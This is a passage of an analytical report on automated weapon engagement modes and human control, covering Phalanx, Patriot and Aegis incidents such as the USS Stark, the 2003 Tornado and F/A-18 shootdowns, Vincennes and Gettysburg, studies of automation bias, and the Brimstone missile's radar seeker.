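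In the same article, the captain, Glenn Brindel, says that he had the gun in a manual mode. But investigators found that it was in standby during the entire attack, and that neither the tactical action officer nor the senior fire control technician had switched it to its manual air-defence mode, according to a file that the U.S. Navy (2018) sent to a freedom-of-information requester. The investigators' account is stronger because they questioned the watch and checked the equipment. The setting matters because in manual mode the gun would have looked for threats and could have recommended fire, whereas in standby it gave the crew no recommendation to approve.

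The crew had time to change the setting. The gun's operator went to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the tactical action officer, and was still away when the missiles arrived. The Mirage turned towards the ship at about 21:05, but nobody in the combat information centre noticed. It launched the first missile from 22.5 nautical miles away at about 21:07, and the missile hit at about 21:09. A lookout's shout of "missile inbound" reached the bridge but not the officer who could have ordered the gun into action. In automatic mode, the gun would not have needed anyone at the panel in the last seconds, but somebody would have had to select that mode earlier.

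The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* argues that Phalanx might have countered both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside to the attacker. The turn would have mattered because Stark's gun faced aft and could swing about 150 degrees to either side, which left a blind wedge across the bow. The missiles came in 30 degrees off the bow, at the edge of that wedge, and the ship held its course throughout.

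The gun's condition also makes it impossible to say with confidence what it would have done. A badly connected wire had made it intermittently fail one of its operability tests, and the fault remained when the ship sailed that morning. The crew had not fired the gun since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. But Brindel's combat systems officer had assured him that it would work in an emergency setting, and the Naval Institute's analysis found no evidence that it was out of action.

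In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel explained that he avoided automatic mode because the gun might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and the United States treated Iraq almost as an ally. This is a fair argument for keeping automatic fire off during a quiet patrol, but it is weaker once a particular aircraft has turned towards the ship. When the first missile was about to hit, the Mirage was about 10 nautical miles away, far outside Phalanx's range, so the gun could have hit the missiles in automatic mode but not the aircraft.

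The damage also shows why a gun crew wants to hit a missile as far from the ship as possible, since a missile can do great harm even without a working warhead. The first Exocet did not explode, but investigators judged it the more damaging of the two because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship.

### USS Missouri and USS Jarrett, 1991

Four years later, during the Gulf War, two American ships had their guns in automatic mode, with different results. Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the battleship USS Missouri, which was bombarding the coast of Kuwait. Missouri released flares and a cloud of chaff, metallic strips that give radars a false target. The missile passed close behind the ship, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

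Missouri's crew switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic during the attack, but they did not fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The frigate USS Jarrett, a few miles away, did not fire at the missile either, because it was out of range.

A later Pentagon review of the war's depleted-uranium incidents found that Jarrett's Phalanx, in an automatic mode, had fixed on Missouri's chaff and fired a burst, and that four rounds hit the battleship. The official outline of the attack does not mention Jarrett. The two accounts are compatible, since the outline concerns the missile and the review concerns the chaff, but the public evidence for the friendly fire is thinner than its frequent retelling suggests.

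The range is plausible, since the review put the ships two or three miles apart, which is well beyond the gun's effective range but within the 5,500 metres its rounds can fly. Why the computer accepted the chaff as a target is harder to explain. Chaff soon drifts at the speed of the wind, so a speed test should reject it. If the account is right, the mistake happened because one ship's decoy worked on another ship's gun, which nobody had planned for. In manual mode, an operator on Jarrett might have seen that the supposed threat lay in Missouri's direction, but might also have fired, with a real missile in the air and only seconds to decide.

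### The Japanese destroyer Yugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder attack aircraft with Phalanx during an exercise west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target for the gun. Both aviators ejected, and the ship's crew picked them up.

Early suspicion fell on the gun, which Japanese defence officials said was supposed to be programmed so that it could not hit the aircraft. But in October, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), Japan's investigation found that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake.

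The finding doesn't establish whether Yugiri's gun chose the wrong target autonomously, though people sometimes cite the incident as such a case. An order to fire could mean that an operator pressed the button in manual mode, or that the crew released a gun that then chose among the objects in front of it. Either way, a person approved the shooting, and that safeguard failed because the officer didn't know the aircraft was where the target should have been.

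The length of the tow cable affects how bad the mistake looks. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. The Intruder was flying at 340 knots and 700 feet. At that speed, the longer cable would put the target 23 seconds behind the aircraft, ample time to let the aircraft pass. With the shorter one, the gap would be about half a second, and no setting or procedure could have made the exercise safe. The cameras on later versions would give an operator a chance to see whether the gun was pointing at the aircraft or the target.

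### USS Gravely and later attacks

Gravely's use of Phalanx on 30 January 2024 was the first since American ships began intercepting Houthi missiles, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at least eight miles away, but this one was about five seconds from Gravely when Phalanx stopped it. A defence official told Military Times that the close call did not mean the Houthis' attacks had become more sophisticated. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the region, credited Gravely with the shootdown but did not mention Phalanx.

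The gun's setting is not public. The missile was probably subsonic, and by the arithmetic above an alert operator could have fired in time. Most people would still guess that Gravely's crew had left Phalanx in automatic, since a crew that expects missiles has good reason to do so. The success is good evidence that the gun can hit such a missile, but we can infer little from it about whether an operator or the automatic mode fired the gun.

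In June 2025, the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner had an even closer call while defending Israel. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* reports that a missile hit one drone less than a mile away, revealing a second behind it that was already too close for the ship's missiles. The ship's 5-inch gun, a much larger weapon than Phalanx, hit the second drone with its third shot, a few hundred feet away. The article says the ship's combat management system decided to use that gun. The system may have selected the gun and left a sailor to fire it, or it may have both selected and fired it.

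According to CENTCOM (2026), missiles, drones and small boats attacked three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 May 2026, and American forces intercepted the attacks. Such a mix would test both the automatic and human-controlled modes of Phalanx, since automatic fire is better suited to missiles and an operator must use the camera to engage boats. There is no confirmed report that any of the three ships fired Phalanx.

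### Land-based Phalanx and Goalkeeper

In 2004, the head of the US Army asked for a better way to defend troops in Iraq against rockets and mortars. The result was a land-based Phalanx linked to separate radars that detect incoming rounds and trace them to their launch point. The first two systems reached Iraq in May 2005. NavWeaps describes a network that detects a round, turns on strobe lights to warn people nearby and authorises the gun to fire.

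Automatic fire is riskier at a base than on the open sea because helicopters and transport aircraft fly in the same airspace as the mortar rounds, and the gun's own rounds fall on other people's land. To reduce the danger on the ground, the Army replaced the ship version's solid tungsten rounds with explosive ones that destroy themselves in flight. These can still hit a helicopter in the line of fire. By most descriptions of Army practice, a person has to check the airspace and then authorize the gun to fire.

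The person making this check is looking for something else in the way, which the computer's tests of speed and course don't cover. The check differs from the approval that a ship's operator gives, because a mortar round falling on the base is clearly hostile.

Mortars also leave more time to respond than fast missiles. Ignoring air resistance, a mortar round fired from 4 kilometres away at 45 degrees flies for about 29 seconds. One type of ammunition for the land-based gun is effective to 2,000 metres and takes 3.7 seconds to reach that distance. The gun must fire about 13 seconds after the mortar does to hit the round there. The radars need part of that time, but several seconds should remain for a trained person with a clear picture of the air traffic to decide. A rocket fired from close by would leave less time.

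The Dutch Goalkeeper is a ship's gun with seven 30-millimetre barrels and its own search and tracking radars. Like Phalanx, it can detect, track and destroy a target without an operator's approval. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a brochure from General Dynamics, which makes the Phalanx gun, calls Phalanx the only deployed weapon of its kind that can do this completely autonomously, but that claim is hard to accept given what Goalkeeper can do.

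A widely quoted figure for Goalkeeper is 5.5 seconds from detecting a sea-skimming missile at twice the speed of sound to destroying it. The gun opens fire when the missile is 1,500 metres away and finishes at 300. Such a missile flies about 2,000 metres in three seconds, so adding three seconds for an operator's approval would let it hit the ship before the gun had finished. The figure describes a planned engagement, not combat, but it shows how little time the designers left for a human decision. The land-based Phalanx crew has time for a check and badly needs one. Goalkeeper's crew would have to take the equivalent precaution beforehand, by keeping friendly aircraft away from the ship or holding the gun's fire while they are close.

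### Super aEgis II

South Korea's Super aEgis II is a sentry gun for borders and bases, and its targets include people. It combines a heavy machine gun with cameras and software that can find and follow a person, from more than two kilometres away according to its maker, DoDAAM. The company's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically. Customers worried that it might make a mistake and asked for safeguards. An operator now reportedly has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate manual command to shoot.

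The password controls who can use the gun, but an operator might enter it once and leave the gun unlocked for hours. The manual command keeps a human in the loop for each attack. If DoDAAM had added only the password, the gun could still have chosen its own targets once unlocked.

Time pressure is a weak argument for automatic fire here. Someone running at 5 metres per second needs almost seven minutes to cover two kilometres, and would come only 15 metres closer during a three-second approval. The other arguments for automation are that sentries get tired and bored, one operator may have to watch several guns, and a cable or radio link may fail. These are real problems for an army with a long border, but more sentries or a second link would also help.

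Targets are much harder to identify than at sea. A small object approaching a warship at 300 metres per second just above the waves is very probably a missile. A person walking towards a fence may be a soldier, a farmer, a defector or someone trying to surrender, and speed and course hardly help to tell them apart. American policy makes a similar distinction, since its exemption for supervised weapons in local defence covers attacks on materiel but not on people.

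The public account of the safeguards comes from DoDAAM, the company that sells the gun. It is believable, because admitting that customers feared mistakes is unlikely to help sales, but it covers only the gun as delivered. An army may set it up differently on a border. DoDAAM's engineers said that adding the safeguards had posed no technical problem, so removing them may not pose one either.

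## How crews perform with automatic fire switched on or off

Requiring a person to give the fire command on Super aEgis II, Aegis or Phalanx improves on automatic fire only if that person sometimes refuses. Missile crews have mistakenly shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, both when the computer could fire alone and when a person had to approve the shot. Inquiries into these accidents explain in detail how approval fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it works, because operators who rightly decline to fire are rarely investigated.

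### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a mobile American system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, but an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. Crews can choose the mode separately for each type of threat, according to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), and in both modes they can abort a missile in flight.

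According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot's designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s meant for the first salvo of a nuclear war. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, had asked one of the contractor's engineers where the logic came from. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. It also gave operators few ways to influence an automatic engagement.

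When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to take part in each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came home very confident in the system. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

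### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile struck at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification request and received no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did.

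The computer had assigned that symbol by comparing the track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing reply, with stored criteria. These were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming down to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado did not reply because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. In addition, nobody had loaded the battery's codes for the simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry found that the battery's encrypted interrogator was working throughout and that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement, which contradicts Scharre's conclusion that the battery could not have recognised the Tornado even if its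 transponder had worked.

A 22-year-old second lieutenant, just out of training, made the decision in a trailer with two enlisted soldiers. Their battery had no data link to headquarters, so the lieutenant asked the other Patriot units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars may have been badly placed to see it. Scharre writes that the crew had seconds to decide, while the Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute. Even a minute was probably too short to find out why the other units could not see the missile.

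According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed, because the aircraft was about to change its flight path. But waiting would seem reckless to anyone who believed the computer's classification, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. Scharre reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. The lieutenant could have withheld approval to fire, but she did not know about the fault, which would have given her a reason to do so.

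Both accounts describe a crew that chose to fire, which fits semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that a person confirmed the shot in some of the 2003 Patriot incidents. In automatic mode, the computer would have fired at the same track sooner, so having a person in the loop only gave the Tornado a little more time.

The American and British findings differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and decided that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British list of contributory factors also includes Patriot's criteria, its rules of engagement and the crew's training. The American finding is a fair judgement on the lieutenant, but the British list is more useful for preventing a repeat because transponders will continue to fail.

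A crew should expect false alarms even from a good classifier when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first phase of the war, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at coalition forces. If Patriot had wrongly classified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The actual record was not far from this. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Scharre reports that Army investigators put the share at a quarter by including a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

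### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army ordered crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery could track targets but not shoot. Automatic mode stayed on for ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond. Standby worked as an interlock, much like the key on an Aegis ship, but its effect depended on the type of threat.

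| Launchers | Supposed anti-radiation missile (semi-automatic) | Supposed ballistic missile (automatic) |
|---|---|---|
| On standby | Battery cannot fire | Battery cannot fire |
| Ready | Battery waits for a person to approve | Battery fires at once |

On 2 April, a battery on the road to Baghdad reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Interference from another Patriot radar probably created the false track. The batteries were lined up along the highway behind the advancing army instead of in their usual spread, which may have made their radars overlap.

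The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley is sure that the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so bringing a launcher to ready would fire it, and the director either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. Two missiles launched at once. They flew to where the ground radar had placed the target, switched on their seekers and found an F/A-18 that happened to be nearby. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missiles and tried to evade them, but they killed him.

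White's transponder was working, and Patriot's radar had classified his jet as an aircraft. That did not protect him, because the battery was firing at a different track. An identification check applies to the track the crew is shooting at, but a missile that uses its own seeker at the end of its flight may hit something else.

A person had to act before the launch, so this was not a failure of automatic fire alone. But that step keeps a human in the loop only if the person knows that the action approves an attack. Commanders had introduced standby to get a second look at each target. The director's order removed that second look without anyone noticing, because the same command meant "prepare" for one kind of threat and "fire" for another.

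Accounts conflict on whether anyone was blamed. Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Scharre writes that nobody was found to be at fault. Both could be true if the Army never acted on the recommendation. Hawley thought that a reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging in hindsight, which seems right because the crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile.

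The Air Force responded by taking away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the order's effect on missile defence was never tested.

### Hawley's case against relying on supervisors

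In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence training wrote to ask how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question led Hawley's laboratory to conduct a long study of the 2003 shootdowns. The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

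Hawley's explanation begins with the change in the operator's job. Someone who works through each engagement by hand keeps watching the tracks and stays in practice. A supervisor mostly watches indicators, and people are bad at watching closely for hours when nothing happens. When something goes wrong, the supervisor notices late and needs time to work out the situation before stepping in. Months of correct behaviour by the machine also make checking it seem pointless. Yet the supervisor needs to understand the system better than a manual operator did, because the only cases left for a person are those the software handles badly.

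Hawley rejects the idea that automation allows shorter training. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its setting. He reports that officials were satisfied a system was under "positive human control" when that meant little more than having somebody at the console.

The Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classification of a track. But it did not lengthen the training much, and its personnel system still reassigned people before they became expert. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of mistakes kept happening in operational tests of new software, especially when a test departed from the script.

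Hawley's account is the testimony of an experienced insider, without the error rates needed to compare trained with untrained crews or one mode with the other. He also has a stake in a warning that proved right. He does not want to abolish automatic fire. He thinks it is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, when a crew that trusted the computer too little could be overwhelmed. His argument is strongest against the reassuring beliefs that switching to semi-automatic restores human judgement and that a supervisor in automatic mode will catch the computer's mistakes.

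### USS Vincennes

The Patriot crews trusted incorrect computer output, whereas fifteen years earlier the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes had disbelieved, or failed to take in, correct data.

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, killing all 290 people on board.

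A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's recollections. In the recordings, the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but people in the combat information centre reported that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might. One sailor had also reported a military code associated with F-14s, which may have come from another aircraft back at the airport. The investigators thought that after this report, stress and the expectation of an attack led crew members to interpret what they saw as one. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

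Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Kahn and colleagues agree, and note that intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend and that an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark the year before. But the system was arguably partly at fault, because the large screens in front of Rogers did not show the aircraft's altitude. To know whether it was climbing, he had to trust someone to read changing numbers aloud from a small display.

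Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, more than three times as long as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado. The extra time did not help, because his crew spent much of it confirming their first idea. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides could see the same track and judged that the aircraft was no threat. Unlike Rogers, he was not in a gun battle and had not just heard that the contact was an F-14.

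If the crew had left the decision to automatic rules, Aegis would at least have used the correct altitude. Whether well-written rules would have spared the airliner, as some have suggested, depends on the rule. One meant for sea-skimming missiles, like Rule A in the Aegis example, would have ignored an airliner at about 12,000 feet. But the crew feared a fighter, and a rule against fighters has to cover that height. Such a rule might cover any track that came from the Iranian coast, closed to within 20 nautical miles and gave no friendly military reply. Flight 655 met all three conditions, so Aegis would have fired under that rule, probably earlier than Rogers did.

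The captain could make the rule safer by requiring a descending track or by exempting anything that sends a civilian code. An enemy could get around either change, since a fighter can attack from level flight and can transmit a false code. If the rule had relied on a "hostile" label instead, it would have used the crew's mistaken label. So the suggestion holds for rules written with an airliner already in mind, but it is doubtful for rules written by a captain mainly worried about F-14s.

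People can also follow crude rules. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual, issued three years after the shootdown, that told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct identification reply did not arrive. A sailor who applied that rule to an airliner would do no better than a system running a badly written doctrine statement.

An article for The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that the crew had set the wrong level of automation because they misjudged whether they were in open conflict. This is hard to accept as the main explanation, because people considered the shot for several minutes before choosing to take it. A more promising use of automation would leave the decision with the captain and have the computer check the crew's statements. An alert that the track was climbing while a sailor was reporting a dive would have addressed the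 actual mistake without giving the computer authority to fire.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members in the first jet ejected just before the missile struck. A second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

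The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Houthi forces had been firing missiles and drones at the ships that night, and the watch on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew should have been able to catch the mistake using the ship's identification equipment and Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening.

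The jets therefore appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators did not know about the identification fault. They took the lack of a friendly reply as information about the aircraft, when their own ship's equipment was at fault. The interlock that Station HYPO describes would do little for a ship that could not reliably receive or match a friendly reply.

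Other problems worsened the crew's understanding of the situation. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before firing. A surveillance aircraft overhead was also having radar problems. Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence, yet it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes.

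The investigators still held the captain responsible. They found that the decision to shoot was wrong given everything available to him, and that the people around him could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted sailors throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping their doubts to themselves and relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly against a mistake.

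None of these published accounts gives the Aegis setting, and the Navy blacked out much of the investigation. The investigators treat the captain's decision as the error, so a person very probably approved the shots. The automation contributed earlier by giving the crew a wrong label, which they believed. In that respect the case resembles the Tornado. It also resembles Vincennes, since The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the crew the jets were friendly.

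The crew did no better at stopping the attack than at approving it. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order might have come too late for the second. The Washington Times reports that the second missile deactivated before impact, which might mean that someone aborted it. In the aircrew's account in The War Zone, its motor burned out before it flew past and fell into the sea, which sounds more like a miss. It is also unclear why Gettysburg did not fire at the third jet. If it held fire because a sailor objected, that would be the only known case of human control working that night.

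A senior officer told The War Zone that the identification problem affected many ships besides Gettysburg. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. It evidently sees software and training as causes, along with the captain's judgement.

### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. These errors roughly match the engagement modes. Someone who has to approve each shot is mainly exposed to errors of commission, as the lieutenant was with the Tornado. A supervisor in automatic mode is more likely to make an error of omission, letting a bad shot go ahead because nothing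 on the display looks wrong.

Experiments can measure these errors, though usually with people who have never operated a missile console. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, 65 per cent of responses followed it, although correct instruments were in view. These results suggest that requiring human approval does not eliminate such errors, since people often accepted bad advice that they could have checked. The study did not measure the error rate of trained crews, who have more practice and far more at stake.

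Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defence in a larger, more recent study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice they could accept or ignore. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The task's difficulty and the adviser's stated competence also affected whether people changed their answers.

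That pattern fits Hawley's complaint about short training, because a soldier who has learned the drills but not the system's weaknesses has the small amount of knowledge that seems most dangerous. The fit is only suggestive. The participants were members of the public, and their mistakes had no lethal consequences. The study also did not compare people who had to approve an attack with people who had to veto one, which would be the most useful comparison for choosing between engagement modes.

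### Has automation worn down human control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air defence systems already show people losing meaningful control of such weapons. Over several decades, they write, militaries have automated one step of the engagement after another, until the operator mainly supervises. To control an attack meaningfully, a person has to understand how the system works, know what is going on around it and have time to question its choice. Bode and Watts argue that automation has reduced all three, while governments still describe the operator as in control. They also worry that this reduced role is becoming the accepted standard for new weapons without anyone having decided that it should.

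The Tornado case supports them on every point, since the lieutenant did not know about the classification fault, had no picture of the wider airspace and had about a minute to decide. But the report's case studies (Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020) are all disasters, so they don't show how often operators in the same position make the right choice. Iran Air 655 also fits the thesis poorly, because its passengers would probably have lived if the crew had paid closer attention to what Aegis had recorded.

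The main counterexample is the Navy's Aegis, which Scharre argues uses automation in the opposite way to the Army's Patriot. Patriot's rules reflected the intentions of its designers and testers, which operators in 2003 did not always understand, whereas Aegis's rules reflect the captain's intentions. On Aegis ships, the decision to fire also rests with a far more experienced officer than the Patriot lieutenant who fired on the Tornado. If that is right, automation need not weaken human control, provided that a military will pay for the people this requires.

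Scharre takes his model from what researchers call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous and complex systems with very few accidents. His best example is the American submarine fleet. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then began a programme of constant inspection and testing, and has not lost a submarine certified under it. Hawley accepts that such organisations exist but says Army Patriot units do not qualify, partly because ordinary personnel practices keep breaking up experienced crews.

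The comparison with submarines makes Aegis look somewhat better than it should. A submarine crew practises its most dangerous routine, diving and surfacing, on every voyage, with no enemy trying to deceive it. An air-defence crew may go years without facing a real attack and then meet an enemy who is trying to confuse it. The Navy's approach has also failed at least twice, on the Aegis cruisers Vincennes and Gettysburg, and humans made the decision to fire both times.

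Gettysburg is stronger evidence against the reply than Vincennes, which was one of the first ships with Aegis. By 2024, the Navy had operated Aegis for four decades and had the practices that Scharre admired, but Gettysburg's crew had hardly trained with the ships and aircraft it was protecting. Tight control seems to depend on recent training at least as much as on the system or the service's philosophy, and training requires enough sailors. When the Navy published the investigation, a senior official told Breaking Defense that 18,000 of the Navy's positions at sea were unfilled.

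## Brimstone: a missile aimed by a person or by its own radar

The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted to replace its BL755 cluster bomb with a weapon that could destroy several Soviet tanks in one pass while the aircraft stayed clear of their air defences. A crew that had to hold a laser on each tank in turn could do neither, so Brimstone was designed to attack autonomously. Warships, by contrast, have automatic modes because attacks arrive too fast for people to respond. Think Defence, a British site on military equipment, dates the RAF's requirement to the early 1980s and the missile's entry into service to March 2005, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

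The first version of Brimstone had only a radar seeker. In 2008 the RAF introduced a version that also had a laser seeker, so a person could mark the target. The crew selects the mode from the cockpit. An RAF briefing, makers' data sheets and government statements describe these modes fairly well, but they contain much less about how reliably the radar distinguishes one vehicle from another, which matters most when nobody has marked the target.

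### The radar seeker

Brimstone's radar transmits at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3 millimetres. Waves this short let a small antenna form a narrow beam, and they work at night and through smoke and dust. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the beam's width as 1 degree, which is about 35 metres at 2 kilometres.

Much of the public detail comes from *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a set of briefing slides by a Tornado squadron's weapons leader. Mulholland describes the seeker as a "push-broom" that scans the ground across the missile's path while the missile's movement carries the scan forward. Alabaster and Lewis (2005), in *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting*, add that the missile dives to about 300 metres and that its radar switches on immediately, because the missile uses it to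 follow the ground as well as to find targets. They estimate that the radar can detect a tank from about 2 kilometres.

Think Defence reports that the missile's computer can use a library of stored targets to distinguish a tank from a truck, a building or a tree, and then choose the best point to hit. The beam is 35 metres wide, much broader than a tank, so the missile probably identifies targets largely by measuring distance precisely. The front of a tank's hull, its turret and its rear return echoes at slightly different moments, in a pattern that differs from a truck's.

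Alabaster and Lewis, of Cranfield University, distinguished recognising an object's class, such as a tank, from identifying its exact type, and were cautious about radar's ability to do either. In favourable tests, radars regularly labelled 80 to 95 per cent of targets correctly, but in realistic battlefield conditions they did little better than chance. A tank may be partly dug in or close to another vehicle, and even a turned turret or an open hatch changes its echo, especially at short wavelengths. These figures describe radar recognition in general in 2005. Brimstone may have done better, and computers have improved greatly since, but there are no public figures for its performance in realistic battlefield conditions.

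### What the crew sets before launch

When nobody marks the target, the crew controls the missile through a few settings that Mulholland lists:

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Target position | Gives the latitude, longitude and altitude of the expected target |
| Start of search | Keeps the missile from accepting a target too early, so it can fly over friendly troops |
| End of search | Keeps the missile from accepting a target beyond the chosen area |
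| Self-destruct point | Destroys a missile that has not found a target |
| Attack mode | Selects a point, column or area attack |

In Think Defence's account, the pilot enters these values directly or receives the target area from elsewhere. Mulholland's slides list manual entry as a future feature, so in 2006 the values probably came from a mission plan or the aircraft's systems. Someone other than the person who fired the missile may therefore have drawn the search zone.

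The missile has only a few seconds in the zone to detect an object, classify it and turn towards it. It would cross a 2-kilometre zone in 4.4 seconds at an assumed speed of 450 metres per second (about Mach 1.3), or in 3.3 seconds at Mach 1.8, the maximum speed that Think Defence gives. According to CSIS, an American think tank, the only miss in 11 trial firings of the later Brimstone 2 in 2016 was a very short-range shot that left too little time to acquire the target.

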